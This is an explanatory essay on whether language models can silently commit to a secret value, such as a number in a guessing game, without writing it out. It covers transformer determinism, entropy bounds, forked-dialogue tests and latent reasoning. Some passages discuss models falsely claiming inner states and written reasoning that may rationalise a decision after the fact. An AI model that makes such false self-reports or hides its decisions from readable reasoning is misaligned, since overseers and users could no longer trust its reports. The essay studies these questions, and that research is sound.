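# Can a language model hold a hidden value without writing it out?

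## What does it mean to hold a value without writing it?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that continue text. People sometimes play guessing games with them. The user writes "think of a number from 1 to 10 but don't tell me", the model replies that it has one, the user asks "is it 4?", and the model replies no. If the model has a number, it must be somewhere the user can't see, but the replies alone don't show whether it has one.

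Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, distinguish three possible explanations for such a "no". The model may have chosen a number, say 7, and be answering truthfully. It may have chosen 4 and be lying. Or it may have chosen no number, so the answer is neither true nor false. We normally discount this third possibility with a human player, because a person who answers "is it greater than five?" has to compare something with five (though, as Huang and colleagues concede, a person could also bluff). It deserves more weight with a language model. Nine out of ten single guesses miss, so an honest player would usually say "no", and a program that is good at producing likely text can say the same without having chosen a number. The model's announcement that it has thought of an integer is also weak evidence that it has. In their own version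 of the game, the researchers wrote that line themselves, so it appeared in the transcript whether or not anything in the model matched it.

### How a model produces a reply

A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A chat model writes all its text one token at a time. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

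Nearly all current chat models are *transformers*, which compute those scores in a stack of layers; GPT-3, an early large model, has 96. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a *residual stream*: each layer reads from the vector and adds its own result, which stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), slightly simplified, the update at one position is h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l), where h(l) is the vector after layer l, and a(l) and f(l) are the outputs of the layer's two parts. The vectors at all positions and layers are the model's *activations*. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into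 the scores for the next token.

The term a(l) comes from *attention*, which moves information between positions. The model computes three vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. Attention compares the current position's query with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and the better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value it copies to the current position. The term f(l) comes from a feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. Because attention doesn't use later positions, only the last position has access to the whole text, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out.

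Attention at each position uses only that position and earlier ones, so new text doesn't change the keys and values of earlier positions. Software therefore stores them in a *key-value cache* instead of recomputing them for each new token. In the guessing game, when the model answers "is it 4?", it can read from the cache what it computed earlier, while it was replying that it had a number. Deleting the cache only causes a delay, however, because running the same model on the same tokens produces the same keys and values again, apart from small rounding differences.

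Chance enters when the software picks a token, and a setting called *temperature*, T, controls how much. The probability of a token with score z is exp(z/T), divided by the sum of the same expression over the whole vocabulary. If the token "7" has a score of 2 and the token "3" has a score of 1, "7" is about 2.7 times as likely as "3" at a temperature of 1, and about 7.4 times as likely at 0.5. At temperature 0, the software by convention always takes the token with the highest score.

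Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, puts these steps in causal order: the tokens so far determine the model's state, the state determines the scores, and then a selection rule picks the next token. The random draw happens outside the network, but the drawn token becomes part of the text and affects everything the model computes afterwards.

A conversation is also just text to the model. The software joins the messages into one long sequence, with markers for who is speaking, and the model continues it. Many current models write *hidden reasoning*, which the user does not see, before they reply. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* gives its length as a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. In the multi-turn conversation the guide describes, the software discards this reasoning after each turn and keeps only the user's messages and the visible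 replies. With Claude Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, applications send earlier reasoning back with each request, and the model can still read it if nobody has changed the conversation that came before it. So whether a number in the hidden reasoning is still there three questions later depends on the product.

### Where the number could be

There are four candidates: the visible text, the hidden reasoning, an external memory and the activations.

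A model can keep a secret in the visible text. *The Stateless AI Guessing Game*, an undated post about prompting earlier models, recommends having the model write the name of its object in base 10, or the name of an animal in a language the player cannot read, such as Hindi or Japanese. The player learns nothing, and the model can read the answer on every later turn.

In hidden reasoning, the model might write "I'll take 7" where the user cannot see it. An external memory is a file, database or page of notes that the surrounding software stores and feeds back to the model. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) built agents with this kind of memory, which update a private note on each turn and receive it in the next prompt.

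In all of these cases the model has written the number down. The choice became a token that later computation uses, whether or not the user can see it. A model that reasons privately can therefore obey the instruction "don't tell me" while breaking the instruction "don't write it."

Only the activations, including the part of them that the cache stores, count as "not written out". They can carry content that the model never writes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens (J-lens), a method for finding the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. When the researchers asked the model Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", the lens found the words "halfway" and "done" as the count went on, though neither word was in the prompt or the output. However, the model can work out its progress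 through a count from the text, and there is no obvious source from which it could work out a secret number.

A *hidden value* is a number, word or answer that is present in the model's activations but not in the text the model has read or written. That text includes hidden reasoning and reinserted notes.

### Kinds of choice

If there is a hidden value in the game, it could have arisen in more than one way, and it may or may not affect the model's later answers. Four terms distinguish these possibilities.

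| Term | Meaning | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Silent commitment | A hidden value that becomes fixed at one point in a conversation and then causes the model's later answers | The activations settle on 7 as the model replies "I have one", and it answers no to "is it 4?" because 7 is not 4 |
| Text-determined choice | A hidden value that the tokens so far fix, so that the same text always gives the same value | Every copy of the conversation that reaches "I have one" holds 7 |
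| Text-independent choice | A hidden value that could have been different although every token so far was the same | Two copies have identical transcripts, yet one holds 7 and the other holds 3 |
| Deferred choice | A value that the model produces only on request, while speaking as if it had chosen earlier | There is no number until the user asks "what was it?", and then the model comes up with 7 |

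These four categories can overlap. A silent commitment could well be text-determined. A model with such a commitment would play a consistent game, but anyone who knew the model and the exact wording of the prompt could work out the number in advance. Most people who ask a model to "think of a number" probably have in mind a text-independent choice, one that could have come out differently with the same prompt. The causal order Shkolnikov gives seems to rule this out, since identical tokens lead to identical states.

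A thought experiment from the same paper illustrates this. Suppose a model plays the game many times at temperature 0, so that every transcript is the same until the user asks for the number, and the temperature is then raised for the final answer. The answers may be any number from 1 to 10, and each will read as if the player had chosen it at the start. But all the runs were in the same state until the final draw, so the difference between a 7 and a 3 can only arise at that draw. The argument rules out a number particular to each run. It leaves open that all the runs shared a leaning towards 7, and Shkolnikov grants that a model may strongly favour one number when someone asks.

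His own term, *deferred commitment*, is close to "deferred choice" but refers to the observer's error of treating a later report as proof of an earlier commitment. He adds that this error is possible even if the model answers deterministically, because the question "which number did you choose?" adds new tokens, and the model answers from the state after those tokens.

The definition of silent commitment also includes a causal clause, to exclude values that are present in the activations but don't affect the model's answers. People often pick seven, so a 7 might stand out in the activations simply because the prompt mentions picking numbers. If the model would have answered "is it 4?" the same way without that 7, it has a hidden value but no commitment.

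### Holding, updating and choosing

A person playing such a game uses three abilities at once, which are easy to confuse. *Holding* a value means keeping it available while other things happen. *Updating* means changing it without writing it down, as when the user says "now add 3 to your number". *Choosing freely* means picking a value that the text did not determine.

In one of his experiments, Shkolnikov tells the model that its secret choice is item 8 on a list, so the model has nothing to choose. Strictly speaking, it has nothing to hold either, because the 8 stays in the text and attention can retrieve it at any time. Huang and colleagues raise this point against earlier tests of memory in language models, which borrowed the *N-back task* from psychology. A person doing that task sees items one at a time and has to say whether the current one matches the one N steps earlier, which requires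 remembering items that are no longer visible. A language model receives the whole series as text and can look back. A good score therefore shows that the model can use its context, which is a different ability from keeping something in mind.

Updating a hidden value requires more than holding one. Huang and colleagues also tried a version of a mind-reading trick in which the model has to think of four numbers, repeat them in order, move some to the end, insert others into the middle, set one aside, and keep discarding numbers until only one remains. The arithmetic guarantees that the remaining number equals the one set aside. To do this without writing anything, a model has to transform the hidden list over many turns. If it fails, we can't determine from the trick alone whether it never chose four numbers, chose them and lost them, or kept them but could not carry out the steps.

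Making a free choice is also different from settling an answer early. If a user asks for the capital of France, the model's activations may well point to Paris before it writes the word. That would be a real hidden value, but not a free choice, because the question has only one correct answer. So there are three separate claims: that a model can hold a value someone gave it, that it can settle an answer the text determines, and that it can make a free choice and keep it. Each needs its own evidence, because good evidence for one can be almost worthless for another.

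### Why it matters

"I've thought of a number" is about as simple as a statement about one's own mind can be. If a model says this when there is no number, its fluency in talking about its inner states is weak evidence that it has them. Huang and colleagues call such statements "false promises" and worry that models may mislead users with them because they are plausible things to write. The guessing game is a case where we can hope to check what a model reports about itself, though one false report wouldn't mean that all its others are false.

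Some tasks also need a secret that stays fixed. The host in Hangman needs one word, and a negotiator may need a minimum selling price. Baldelli and colleagues give a more serious example, in which a medical student practises diagnosis by questioning a model that plays a patient with an undisclosed condition. If there is no fixed condition, the answers may each sound reasonable but together fit no single illness, and the student would be unlikely to notice.

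The third reason is that people read a model's written reasoning to find out why it did what it did. If a model can settle on an answer in its activations before it writes any reasoning, the written steps may come after the decision and play little part in it, whereas if nothing is settled until a token appears, the decision happens in the text. Explanations that a user requests afterwards are even weaker evidence, because the choice is already in the text and, as Shkolnikov notes, the model may be producing a rationale that fits it rather than reporting a reason that led to it.

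## Does a transformer have anywhere to keep a silent choice?

A transformer has plenty of room for a secret number in its activations, where later positions could read it. But as long as the weights stay fixed, the text determines everything in the activations. The model can therefore hold a number, but it can't choose one that might have been different given the same text.

### Why the text fixes the activations

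The model looks up a vector for the first token in a table that doesn't change during a conversation. Each layer then transforms that vector using fixed weights, so the first token determines everything the model computes at that position. At the second position, the model uses only the same weights, the second token's vector and what it computed at the first position, so the first two tokens determine the results. The same reasoning applies to every later position.

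If x is the prompt, r is the model's reply and A is all the activations at the end of the reply, then A = F(x, r), where F depends only on the weights. F involves no random draw, because software outside the network picks the tokens. If the activations contain a secret number S, then S is a function of A, and therefore of x and r.

The key-value cache doesn't give a transformer a separate place to keep a silent choice, because its keys and values are computed from the residual stream. At each position, a layer rescales the residual stream and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get a key or a value, and it also rotates keys by an amount that depends on the position. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked this in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, using six small models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. When they recomputed the keys and values from the residual stream, the results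 exactly matched the cached ones in every layer with ordinary attention. They also had each model write 30 tokens twice, always taking the highest-scoring token, once with the cache and once by reprocessing the whole text at each step. All six models wrote the same tokens both times, but they took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long without the cache.

Another of their tests bears on whether information could be stored outside the residual stream. They ran a small model on the question "What language is spoken in France?" and replaced its residual stream at one layer with the one from "What is the capital of Australia?". The model answered "Canberra" whichever layer they used, so nothing outside the residual stream was still leading it towards "French".

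One model, Gemma 3-4B, needed a more careful recomputation. Most of its layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, and the keys there depend on a token's place in the window. Simple recomputation didn't account for this and cut the model's score on a multiple-choice test from 49.2% to 25.0%, about the level of guessing. But software can work out a token's place in the window by counting, so the failure isn't evidence of any information beyond the text.

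Deleting a cache could lose information in one situation. Suppose a model writes "I'll take 7" in its hidden reasoning and then replies "I have one". The vectors at the reply's positions may carry the 7, because the model could attend to the reasoning while writing the reply. If the software then removed the reasoning but kept those vectors, the remaining text would no longer determine what the cache contains, and recomputing the cache from that text would erase the 7. But this wouldn't be a silent choice, because the model first wrote the 7 as a token.

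### Rounding errors

In practice the same text doesn't always produce exactly the same activations. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change its result. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20 gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts first, it gets 0.1.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the variation that users see to the load on the server. A server handles requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. The researchers gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".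 When the researchers switched to software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

*The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compares the text that three open models wrote for school mathematics problems with and without the cache. With 16-bit numbers, the two texts diverged in all 31,500 pairs of runs, but when Chodavarapu and Xu repeated the comparison with 32-bit numbers, no token changed. More precise arithmetic would not have removed the difference if the cache had held information that was missing from the text, so the divergence does not contradict the claim that the cache is dispensable. Qasim and colleagues also used a 16-bit format and found no divergence, though over shorter outputs and on different hardware. The size of the effect is hard to judge, because the average gap between the two sets of token probabilities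 for one model, LLaMA-2, is about 10.7 in one of Chodavarapu and Xu's experiments and 0.11 in another.

A rounding error could in principle make a silent choice. If the activations at "I have one" were almost evenly balanced between 7 and 3, a tiny error might tip them towards 7, and the cache would preserve the result for the rest of the conversation. The text would not determine that choice, and deleting the cache might well change the number. But the layers would have to amplify a minute difference into a definite number. In the Feynman runs, rounding errors had no visible effect for 102 tokens, then appeared where a selection rule had to pick a single winner among the scores. There seems to be no reported case of a model choosing a secret value this way, and for most purposes it is safe to assume that the same text gives the same activations.

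### What a text-determined choice can look like

Even if the text determines the model's choice, a player who can't run the model may be unable to predict it. The function from text to number could be very irregular. For example, "think of a number" might give 7 while "Think of a number." gives 3.

Software can also supply the randomness as text. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) describes *seed-conditioning*, in which small models receive an arbitrary string at the start of the text, unrelated to what follows. Different strings led to varied and original outputs even when the software always took the highest-scoring token. One explanation the paper offers is that a seed fixed at the start may help a model coordinate several random decisions that depend on each other, instead of making them one at a time. In a guessing game, the application could put a random string into the prompt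 where the player can't see it, and a suitably trained model would derive its number from the string. The number would vary from game to game but stay fixed within each one. The model's choice would still be text-determined, because the same string would always give the same number.

### How much randomness a reply can supply

The model's own sampled words are another source of variation, and their contribution can be bounded. The usual measure is *entropy*, the uncertainty about an outcome in bits. If a number S has the value s with probability p(s) over many runs with the same prompt x, its entropy is H(S|x) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s). The entropy is 0 bits if the number is the same in every run, and 1 bit if it is equally likely to be either of two values.

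Suppose that the secret is already fixed when the model finishes saying that it has one. It is then a function of the prompt x and the reply r, so nothing about it remains uncertain to someone who has both and can compute the function: H(S|x, r) = 0. The joint uncertainty about the reply and the secret is

H(S, r|x) = H(r|x) + H(S|x, r) = H(r|x).

The secret alone can't be more uncertain than the secret and the reply together, and therefore

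H(S|x) ≤ H(r|x).

In words, the secret can vary between runs only as much as the wording of the reply does.

| Reply after "think of a number" | Entropy of the reply | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Always "DONE" | 0 bits | The same number in every run |
| "Done." in 90% of runs, "Done!" in 10% | 0.47 bits | At most two numbers, with one of them in at least 90% of runs |
| Two equally likely wordings | 1 bit | At most two numbers |
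| Sixteen equally likely wordings | 4 bits | All ten numbers from 1 to 10, but not equally often |

A uniform choice among ten numbers needs log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. The last row of the table has more than that but still can't provide a uniform choice, because sixteen wordings can't be divided evenly among ten numbers. At best, the model could assign two wordings to each of six numbers and one to each of the other four, which gives 3.25 bits. Meeting the bound is therefore necessary but not sufficient.

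The bound matters most for experiments that force the model's reply, as Shkolnikov's does with the single word "DONE", because a fixed reply leaves no room for a choice that varies between runs. An ordinary chat reply such as "Okay, I've got one! Go ahead and guess" has many possible wordings, and its entropy could easily exceed 3.32 bits, which would leave room for a number that differs from run to run. But the model would need an internal rule that consistently assigns different numbers to different wordings, and it isn't obvious why training would produce one. The number would also be encoded in the visible reply, hidden only by the difficulty of decoding it.

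Hidden reasoning avoids this problem. If the model draws the token "7" from ten equally likely digits in its private reasoning, that one token supplies all 3.32 bits, and r in the formula has to include it. Words the model samples on later turns also add entropy, but a number that depends on them wasn't fixed when the model said it had one.

### Keeping a number and changing it

Once a number is in the activations, the model can keep it with very little extra computation. Suppose an 80-layer model is replying "I have one" and the number appears in the residual stream after layer 40. Layer 41 computes its keys and values from that stream, so a later position can read the number at layer 41 or above. That position can be one sentence or ten turns later, as long as the model can still attend to the earlier text. The original copy stays in place, so the model can read it again for every question.

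Changing the number without writing it down takes more layers. Suppose each change takes four. The user says "add 3 to your number", and the model reads the number at layer 41 and has the sum after layer 44. Later positions can only read the sum from layer 45 up, so when the user then says "now double it", the doubled number appears after layer 48. Each change moves the result four layers up, and information can't travel back down the stack, so the model can make at most (80 − 40) / 4 = 10 changes this way. In general, a model with L layers whose number forms at layer l, and which needs k layers per change, can make at most (L − l) / k changes, rounded down.

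The tenth result in the example would appear after layer 80. The model could use it to pick the next token, but no later position could attend to it. If the user then asks "is it greater than 50?", reading the number and making the comparison takes some layers, so nine changes is a more realistic limit. If the model writes the number down, the written token enters at the first layer and all 80 layers are available again.

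This limit applies to changes the model must make one after another. If the user says "add 3", "add 5" and "take away 2", a later position could total the three changes at once and add 6 to the original number. Not every sequence allows such a shortcut, and the card-trick task of Huang and colleagues, in which numbers are moved, inserted and discarded, probably offers fewer of them. It is also unknown how much computation an update takes, and the amount may differ between operations. The figures here only illustrate why a model's success at holding a number is weak evidence of how many times it can silently change that number.

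A model may also answer consistently by working the number out again from the opening messages at every new question, instead of reading a stored one. If it applied the same rule to the same words each time, it would get 7 each time, and a player would see no difference from a model that had stored 7 at the beginning. In the 80-layer example, recomputing the number would take about the same depth as reading a stored one, since the number would again appear after layer 40, only at a new position.

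Changing the model's activations can help show whether it retrieves a stored number or recomputes one from the user's first message. If it retrieves the number, replacing the activations at "I have one" with those for a 3 should make it answer as though its number were 3. If it recomputes the number, the replacement should have little effect. Only retrieval counts as a silent commitment. Recomputation is also more fragile. To produce the same number each time, it has to ignore everything the user has said since the first message, but later positions can attend to all of it, and a question such as "is it 4?" may well shift the result towards or away from 4.

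### A theorem about public conversations

Baldelli and colleagues claim a more general limit that doesn't depend on how a model works inside. They define a *public-only chat agent* as one that draws each reply y(t) from a distribution π that depends only on the public conversation so far, H(t−1), and the user's new message, x(t). A transformer without hidden reasoning or private notes fits this definition. Its cache doesn't count as private state because it can be rebuilt from the conversation.

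They then define a class of tasks in which the agent first privately chooses a secret s from a set D. A fixed rule R then uses the secret, the history and the latest message to determine the correct reply. In Hangman, D is a dictionary, and the correct reply tells the player whether the guessed letter is in the word and where. An agent satisfies *hidden-state consistency* if all its replies are the ones R prescribes for some fixed secret. It satisfies *public underdetermination* if some other secret remains compatible with the conversation until the rules of the task have narrowed the options to one. The theorem is that no public-only agent can guarantee both.

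They prove this by comparing two possible secrets. Suppose the player has guessed only the letter E, and the host has shown a five-letter word with an E at the end and nowhere else. The word could be "apple" or "house". The player now guesses P. If the secret is "apple", the host must show two Ps, and if it is "house", the host must say that there is no P. But the public conversation is the same in both cases, so a public-only agent draws its reply from the same distribution in both and can't be certain to answer correctly each time. Randomness doesn't help, because the draw is independent of the secret.

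Baldelli and colleagues conclude that consistency must fail for at least one of the secrets, and that an agent can avoid this only by revealing something about the secret in public. The theorem seems to have had no published reply, but there is a simple case to test it on. Consider an agent that always plays "apple". (This objection, and the narrower reading of the theorem that follows from it, are not taken from the literature.)

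The agent doesn't need any private memory, since the word is built into its policy and it can compute every reply from the public conversation. It satisfies hidden-state consistency, because all its replies are correct for "apple". It also seems to satisfy public underdetermination, because "house" and many other words still fit the conversation after the E. Almost any host who follows the rules and doesn't reveal the word meets this condition, because it applies only while more than one word is still possible. So a public-only agent appears to meet both definitions, and the theorem as stated appears to be false.

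The problem is that the proof requires more than the definition of consistency does. The definition requires replies to be correct for *some* fixed secret, while the proof requires the same policy to reply correctly whether the secret is "apple" or "house". An agent whose secret is always "apple" can meet the definition even though its replies would be wrong if the secret were "house".

An agent that always plays "apple" arguably hasn't chosen anything, and the task's definition requires a choice. But the general claim fails even without that example, because an agent could pick its word by applying a complicated rule to the user's first message. Most players would find this agent a perfectly good opponent. It would play "apple" in one conversation and "house" in another, and it would be consistent in both without any private state.

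Another way to defend the theorem is to demand more secrecy. In the abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Baldelli and colleagues write "secrecy" where the full paper has public underdetermination. If secrecy means that even someone with a copy of the agent can't work out the word, then neither the apple agent nor the agent with the complicated rule keeps its word secret. The theorem is then true, but it is close to a restatement of the determinism argument, because a secret that can be computed from the conversation isn't hidden from someone who can do the computation.

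The proof shows only that a public-only agent can't keep to a secret that varies independently of the public conversation. Suppose someone draws a word from a hat, shows it to the agent and then deletes it from the conversation. The remaining conversation could be the same whether the word was "apple" or "house", so an agent that sees only that conversation can't answer correctly in both cases. But the agent could still keep to a secret that is determined by the text of the conversation, and so could play Hangman consistently. The theorem therefore can't by itself explain why public-only agents did so badly in Baldelli and colleagues' Hangman experiments.

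### Recurrent models and latent reasoning

Other architectures can allow more silent updates. A *recurrent neural network*, an older design, reads text one token at a time and keeps a single state of fixed size. At each token it computes a new state from the old one and the token: s(t) = f(s(t−1), token t). Each update can use the whole previous state, so a stored number can change at every token without moving to a higher layer each time. Unlike a transformer, a recurrent network can't look back at earlier text, so its state has to hold anything it will need later. *State-space models*, a newer family, also keep a fixed-size state. Many allow only simple linear updates within a layer so that training can run in parallel, and they therefore gain less depth of sequential computation than recurrent networks do.

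Some transformers run the same group of layers several times before producing a token. If the model in the earlier example ran its upper 40 layers three times, it would have room for thirty changes instead of ten, but the number would still be limited.

The starting state and the tokens still determine the choice, because neither the function f nor a repeated group of layers contains a random draw. A recurrent network that starts from the same state and reads the same tokens ends in the same state. If someone deleted that state, they could rebuild it by running the text through the network again, as with a transformer's cache.

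*Latent reasoning* goes further by letting a model reason for many steps without writing tokens. *DLaR* (2026), a paper on adding randomness to this kind of reasoning, describes an early method called Coconut, which replaces written reasoning steps with continuous hidden states. The software feeds the model's output vector back in as the next input instead of picking a token and feeding that in. Ten such steps in an 80-layer model run through 800 layers in sequence, so the model could use a full pass for each silent change to a number. A number in these vectors would count as a hidden value because it never becomes a token.

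*DLaR* also identifies determinism as the main weakness of the early methods. A model that writes out its reasoning draws each token at random, so removing the tokens also removes the randomness. A model that uses Coconut to reason about which number to pick will reach the same result every time it gets the same prompt. A related method, Soft Thinking, feeds in a weighted mixture of token vectors, which might be mostly "7" with some "3" and some "4". The mixture keeps several options open but does not pick one.

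Researchers have been putting the randomness back, mainly so that a model can try several routes to a solution. According to *GTS* (2026), the usual approach is to switch off parts of the network at random or add noise of a fixed strength to the vectors. *GTS* reports that stronger noise often disturbs the model without producing more useful lines of reasoning, and it trains a small extra module to decide what kind of noise suits the context. *Latent Thought Flow* (2026) draws each latent step from a learned bell-shaped distribution, and *LEPO* (2026) uses another kind of random noise for the same purpose. In *Latent Path Exploration via Potential-Guided Subtrajectory Balance*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) found that the sampled paths moved further apart as the reasoning went on.

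The determinism argument no longer holds when noise is injected. If n is the noise, the activations are F(x, r, n) and the bound becomes H(S|x) ≤ H(r, n|x), so a choice independent of the text becomes possible. Zeng and Zhang observed diverging paths, which suggests that a small random change inside a model can grow into a real difference, although their paths were attempts at arithmetic and logic problems, not secret numbers.

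*The Free Transformer* (Fleuret, 2025) proposes what may be the closest design to a player who decides before speaking. It conditions the text on random hidden variables, which the model learns to use during training without labels for what they should mean. A news report in The Decoder, *Meta's Free Transformer introduces a new approach to LLM decision-making*, gives Fleuret's example of a program that writes film reviews. A standard transformer settles whether a review is positive or negative only as it picks words, while a model with random hidden variables can settle this before the first word. In a guessing game, such a variable could stand for the secret number.

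A number chosen this way would last only as long as the software kept the random values or the vectors computed from them. An ordinary transformer can lose its cache between turns and rebuild it from the transcript. Here the transcript wouldn't be enough, so a model that lost its random values would have to draw a new number.

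## Can a model answer consistently without having chosen anything?

A player can answer consistently throughout a guessing game without ever choosing an object, as long as at least one object fits all the answers. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that chat models play twenty questions this way. In their example, the user asks a model to "think of an object without saying what it is" and then asks yes/no questions. On their account, the model picks no object at the start and produces each answer when the question arrives, in a way that fits the earlier answers. They call the range of objects that still fit a "superposition", which shrinks with each new answer.

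Their evidence comes from regenerating the model's last reply, which many chat interfaces allow. Suppose the player gives up and the model names an object that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits them equally well. Shanahan and colleagues allow for exceptions, such as a model that records its object in a hidden monologue.

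Tufino (2026), in *Demystifying the oracle*, compares the model's behaviour to a "surprise" version of twenty questions that the physicist John Archibald Wheeler described, in which the people answering have not agreed on a word. Each of them only needs to have in mind some word that fits every answer so far, and the guesser can still arrive at a word.

### Why the two players produce the same games

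Suppose an early chooser picks a number from 1 to 10, each with equal probability, and answers questions about it truthfully. A deferring player doesn't pick a number. When asked a question, it works out what share of the numbers that fit its earlier answers would make the answer "yes", and says yes with that probability.

The first question is "is it above 5?" Five of the ten numbers are, so the deferring player says yes with probability 1/2. After a yes, the numbers 6 to 10 remain, and it says yes to "is it 7?" with probability 1/5. It therefore gives both answers with probability 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10. The early chooser gives these two answers only if it picked 7, which also has probability 1/10. If the second answer is no instead, the deferring player's probability is 1/2 × 4/5 = 4/10. The early chooser gives those answers if it picked 6, 8, 9 or 10, which also has probability 4/10.

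The match isn't special to this example. Let p(s) be the probability that the early chooser picks the secret s. Let C(t) be the set of secrets that fit the first t answers, and P(C(t)) their total probability, so that P(C(0)) = 1. The early chooser gives a particular series of T answers exactly when its secret is in C(T), which has probability P(C(T)). The deferring player gives the answer at step t with probability P(C(t)) / P(C(t−1)). By the chain rule, the probability of a series is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it:

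P(C(1))/P(C(0)) × P(C(2))/P(C(1)) × … × P(C(T))/P(C(T−1)) = P(C(T)).

Each numerator cancels the next denominator, so both players give any series of answers with the same probability. This is still true if the guesser bases each question on earlier answers, because both players face the same guesser after the same transcript. If the guesser then asks for the number, the deferring player names s with probability p(s) / P(C(T)), which again matches the early chooser. Computer scientists call this equivalence the "principle of deferred decisions" and use it to analyse randomised algorithms. For example, they can treat a shuffled deck as if chance settled each card only when someone turned it over.

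Ordinary language-model training arguably favours a player that answers without first choosing a secret. The model learns to predict the next token of existing text, and its penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the actual next token. A transcript of a game between people doesn't usually contain the secret until the end. If the people in these games pick uniformly from 1 to 10, the best prediction for "is it above 5?" is an even chance of yes and no, for a penalty of 1 bit. A model that had silently chosen 7 and gave "yes" a probability of 99% would have a penalty near zero in half the games and 6.6 bits in the other half, an average of about 3.3. This argument is based on the training objective, not on measurements, and later training on a model's own conversations could reward something else.

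### What a transcript can show

The two players are equally likely to produce any given transcript, so no transcript, however long, is evidence for one over the other. A contradiction would show that a player had lost track of its answers, but neither player ever contradicts itself.

*Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), a set of tests for language models, includes a version of twenty questions that checks only whether the model contradicts itself. The model is told to pick a secret word from a fixed set, and the user asks about categories, such as whether the word is a type of mammal. The model loses as soon as an answer conflicts with earlier ones, and some questions are traps that leave only one consistent answer. A player that put off choosing a word but kept track of which words were still possible would win every game, so a high score shows that the model can keep its answers consistent but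 not whether it ever picked a word.

Comparing many transcripts can expose a deferring player that gets the probabilities wrong. Suppose a player says no to every single-number guess until one number is left. Each game is consistent, but the secret is always the last number the guesser tries. If the player had chosen a number at the start and the guesses came in random order, that would happen in one game in ten. A model at temperature 0 could easily behave like this, because "no" is the more likely answer to "is it 4?" as long as several numbers are equally likely.

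The deferring player is another apparent counterexample to the theorem of Baldelli and colleagues. It sees only the public conversation, yet in every game its answers are consistent with some secret, which isn't determined until the questions settle it. Someone with a copy of the agent that always plays "apple" could work out its secret in advance, but a copy of the deferring player wouldn't help, because there is no secret yet. The theorem excludes this player only if the secret has to exist from the start. The definition of the task requires that, but the guesser can't check it from the answers.

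### What forks add

The two players differ in how they would have answered other questions, and a *forked dialogue* tests for this difference. The experimenter copies a conversation at some point, say after "I have one", and continues each copy with a different question. An early chooser that picked 7 has 7 in every copy, while a deferring player chooses a number separately in each.

A player that defers its choice can still pass by luck. The table gives the chance that an ideal deferring player passes, assuming ten equally likely numbers and answers drawn at random in each copy.

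| Questions after the fork | Result that fits an early choice | Chance that a deferring player gives it |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it above 5?" in two copies | Same answer in both | 50% |
| "Is it above 5?" in ten copies | Same answer in all | 0.2% |
| "Which number is it?" in two copies | Same number in both | 10% |
| "Is it 1?", "is it 2?" and so on, in ten copies | Exactly one yes | 39% |
| The same ten, and "which number is it?" in an eleventh | Exactly one yes, to the number named | 4% |

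Baldelli and colleagues use the last design. One branch asks the model to reveal its secret, and each of the others asks about one candidate that still fits. They sort failures by whether the model says yes to its revealed secret and another candidate, says yes only to other candidates, or says no to all of them. An ideal deferring player will sometimes fail in each of these ways. In the ten-number game, it says no to every candidate about 35% of the time.

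Regenerating a reply is the simplest kind of fork, in which every copy gets the same question. Tufino built a classroom version of twenty questions around regeneration and describes one game with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model had answered that its object was man-made. Asked 16 times from that point whether the object was relatively small, it answered yes 14 times and no twice. Continuing from a "yes" led to a lamp. When the game continued from a "no", the model confirmed that the object transported people and had four wheels, and the game ended with a car.

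Tufino takes the split of 14 to 2 as confirmation that the model had no fixed object. That inference seems hasty, because lamps vary in size, so a player with a lamp in mind might answer either way. The later answers are better evidence, since a player with a lamp in mind should deny that it transports people. But this is a single game, which Tufino chose as an illustration.

Shanahan and colleagues also slightly overstate their case when they write that a changed reveal could not happen if the model had really thought of an object. Software picks tokens at random, so a model can hold 7 and still occasionally write 3. Shkolnikov demonstrates this with two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He showed them an equipment log with seven warnings and asked whether it recorded more than five. The models could give the true answer, "yes", a higher probability, and the sampler could still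 pick "no". Across his tests of this kind, about one in five sampled answers was false when the sampler's settings allowed a false answer at all. Those false answers don't show that the log had no fixed number of warnings. With a secret number, it therefore matters how often the forks disagree or, better, what probability the model gives each answer. A model that puts 95% on 7 and once writes 3 is a different case from one that spreads its probability over all ten numbers.

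### When the forks agree

Agreement between the forks is harder to interpret. They will agree if the text so far determines the choice, which may be a real silent commitment. But they will also usually agree if the player chooses only when asked and strongly favours one answer. If it has a 99% chance of naming 7, ten forks will all name 7 about 90% of the time.

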